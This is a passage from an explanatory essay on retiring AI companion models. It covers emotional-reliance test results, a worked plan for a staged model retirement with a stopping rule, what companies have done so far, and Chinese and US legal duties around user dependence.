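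A later version of the test uses simulated users who keep up the pressure over a long conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 85.7% of GPT-5.1's replies complied with the policy on emotional reliance. The figure rose to 98.5% for GPT-5.4, fell to 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and was 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Violations were therefore more than five times as common with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4. OpenAI makes these conversations deliberately difficult and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for under-18s. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role play with users it believes are minors, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

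No published study seems to have shown that models with better scores on these tests leave their users less dependent or less distressed. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, because attachment was highest with a moderately warm AI, not the warmest one. A benchmark that penalises each warm reply would probably give the warmest version the worst score, even though a milder one produced stronger attachment.

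These tests also don't measure what existing users would lose. A more emotionally distant replacement may score better and protect new users from becoming dependent. But to someone who has talked to the old model for two years, it is a companion that has turned cold, the change that caused so much mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI describes a way to estimate how often a new model will break the rules in real use, which is to have it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this. A company could do the same with the chats of consenting companion users, then show them both replies without saying which model wrote which. It would then learn, before retiring the old model, whether most of them prefer the old reply or say the new one "isn't her". Because the method replaces only one reply at a time, it would miss differences that appear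 over weeks.

To test whether benchmark scores predict how a version affects users, a company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions for three months and compare the two groups' panel scores. After several such comparisons, it would know whether the version with the better benchmark score usually leaves people less dependent.

### One retirement, step by step

One example is the app where 2,000 people still choose an old model. The model is expensive to run, and the company wants to retire it in the spring.

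The company starts by rating the change on Do and colleagues' four risk dimensions. Relational discontinuity is high, because users will lose the particular model they talk to. Population vulnerability depends on whether the 2,000 people include minors or people using the app for their mental health, so the company checks. It still controls the other two dimensions, communication and transition support. Do and colleagues suggest asking what users rely on to recognise and reach their companion, and keeping everything that doesn't have to change. The company can carry over each character's name, instructions, stored memories and voice.

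The company then announces the retirement 90 days ahead. The evidence that notice by itself reduces distress is weak, and three months may give some people longer to worry. Notice is mainly useful because it leaves time for the other steps. The company should say exactly what will stop, when, for whom and whether the decision is final. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could reverse the change got stuck trying to fix it, so a vague hint that the model "may return" could be unkind. If the company hasn't decided whether to bring the model back, it should say so.

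From the day of the announcement, users can export their chats, together with the character's instructions and memories, in a form that other apps can read. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that after the Chinese closures of July 2026, some people uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to resurrect their partners. It is unknown whether this comforts people or keeps them searching, but they can only choose to try it if they have an export.

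On the retirement date, the company removes the old model for new users but lets existing users keep it for another six months. However, the old model may be less safe, just as GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis when Keeman and Keeman tested it. Sending every emotional conversation to a newer model would remove the part of the relationship that matters most to these users, so the company could switch models only for conversations about immediate danger and tell users about this beforehand.

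A farewell should be optional and take place with the old model, without new filters, because people who said goodbye to the coldest version in Kirk and colleagues' trial were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. The companion also shouldn't plead to stay. Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no major companion platform had yet designed a deliberate ending. They recommend drawing on a theory of grief in which people adapt by moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. A company might apply this by keeping the old chats available but sending no notifications about them. One of their designs is a companion in the form of a cloud, with a limited life that the user knows about from the start.

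After the six months, the company moves 100 randomly chosen users to the new model, then 500 two weeks later, then the rest. Users the panel flags as dependent and without support go last, after someone has contacted them personally. This gives the company time to fix problems first, but calm early stages are weak evidence of how those users will cope.

The company needs to write its stopping rule before the first stage. Suppose 1% of these users would report severe distress in any two weeks even without the change, and the company decides to pause if four or more of the first 100 report it. If the retirement had no effect, the rule would still trigger about 2% of the time. If the retirement raised the true rate to 5%, the rule would trigger about 74% of the time, missing a fivefold increase in about one case out of four. The rule also works only if nearly everyone answers the questionnaire,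 so the company should count non-responders and try to reach them. Any suicide attempt should halt the rollout until an independent clinician has reviewed the case.

During a pause, users who want the old model get the same version back rather than an imitation. The company sends follow-up surveys after a week, a month and six months, including to people who have closed their accounts. If it publishes the results, other companies can use them to decide how much notice to give.

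A company that is running out of money can't do most of this, but it could set aside enough in advance to pay for an export service and a few weeks of operation, as some businesses do for refunds.

### What companies have done so far

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said users would get plenty of notice before any later retirement, but they got about two weeks. Subscribers had been able to use the old model for six months by then, about as long as the extra access in the plan above, though the company had never told them how long it would last.

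Character.AI came closest to a gradual withdrawal. It set a daily limit for teenagers before its ban and gave some of them a grace period after it. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to export their chats. Neither of these companies nor OpenAI appears to have published a stopping rule or a follow-up of the people affected.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. With the weights, the company could bring back the exact model, which matters if users care whether it is the same one. But preserving the weights doesn't give users any right to talk to that model, and it doesn't involve measuring how they react to losing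 it.

### What the law requires

China's 2026 rules come closest to a legal duty to detect dependence. The companion chatbot laws that New York and California passed in 2025 focus on suicide and self-harm.

| Duty | China's 2026 rules | New York's 2025 law | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to signs of dependence | Yes, when the company discovers them | No | No |
| Respond to signs of suicide risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
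| Report to the authorities | Safety assessments, with no dependence score | No | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| Warn users before closing a service | Yes, if possible | No | No |

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) uses China's draft rules to compare the US and Chinese approaches. It describes US law as leaving users to judge their own relationships with AI and intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. China instead treats users as vulnerable within these relationships and tries to protect them more broadly. A Chinese standards body listed "addiction and dependence" on humanlike AI as a risk in September 2025, before the draft rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

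シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full Chinese text into Japanese. Article 10 requires companies to be able to warn users about excessive dependence. Under Article 18, a company that finds a user becoming too dependent must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI. This is a weak remedy, since many grieving users already know that. The same article requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. In the translated text this reminder applies to everyone, though Latham & Watkins present it as a measure for dependent users.

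The rules don't define dependence, set a threshold or require companies to check that their detection works. Article 23 lists what a safety assessment must cover, including how the company identifies users in extreme states, how long people use the service and how old they are, but the list doesn't include dependence. The December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) would have required companies to assess how dependent users were.

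Two other articles apply to planned changes. Article 22 requires a new assessment when new technology significantly alters a service, which could well include replacing the model behind a companion. Article 20 requires notice before a service closes but sets no minimum period, so a day's notice might be enough. A company that finds a user in clear danger of suicide must also contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Applying that duty to everyone a panel flags would be alarming, because in the example above about 12 families would get an unnecessary call for every family that needed one.

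The Chinese lawyers 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They want more precise rules that consider mental condition and require a risk assessment in advance. This would bring the law closer to rating a change before it happens, but companies would have to collect or infer health information about their users, most of whom would not be at risk.
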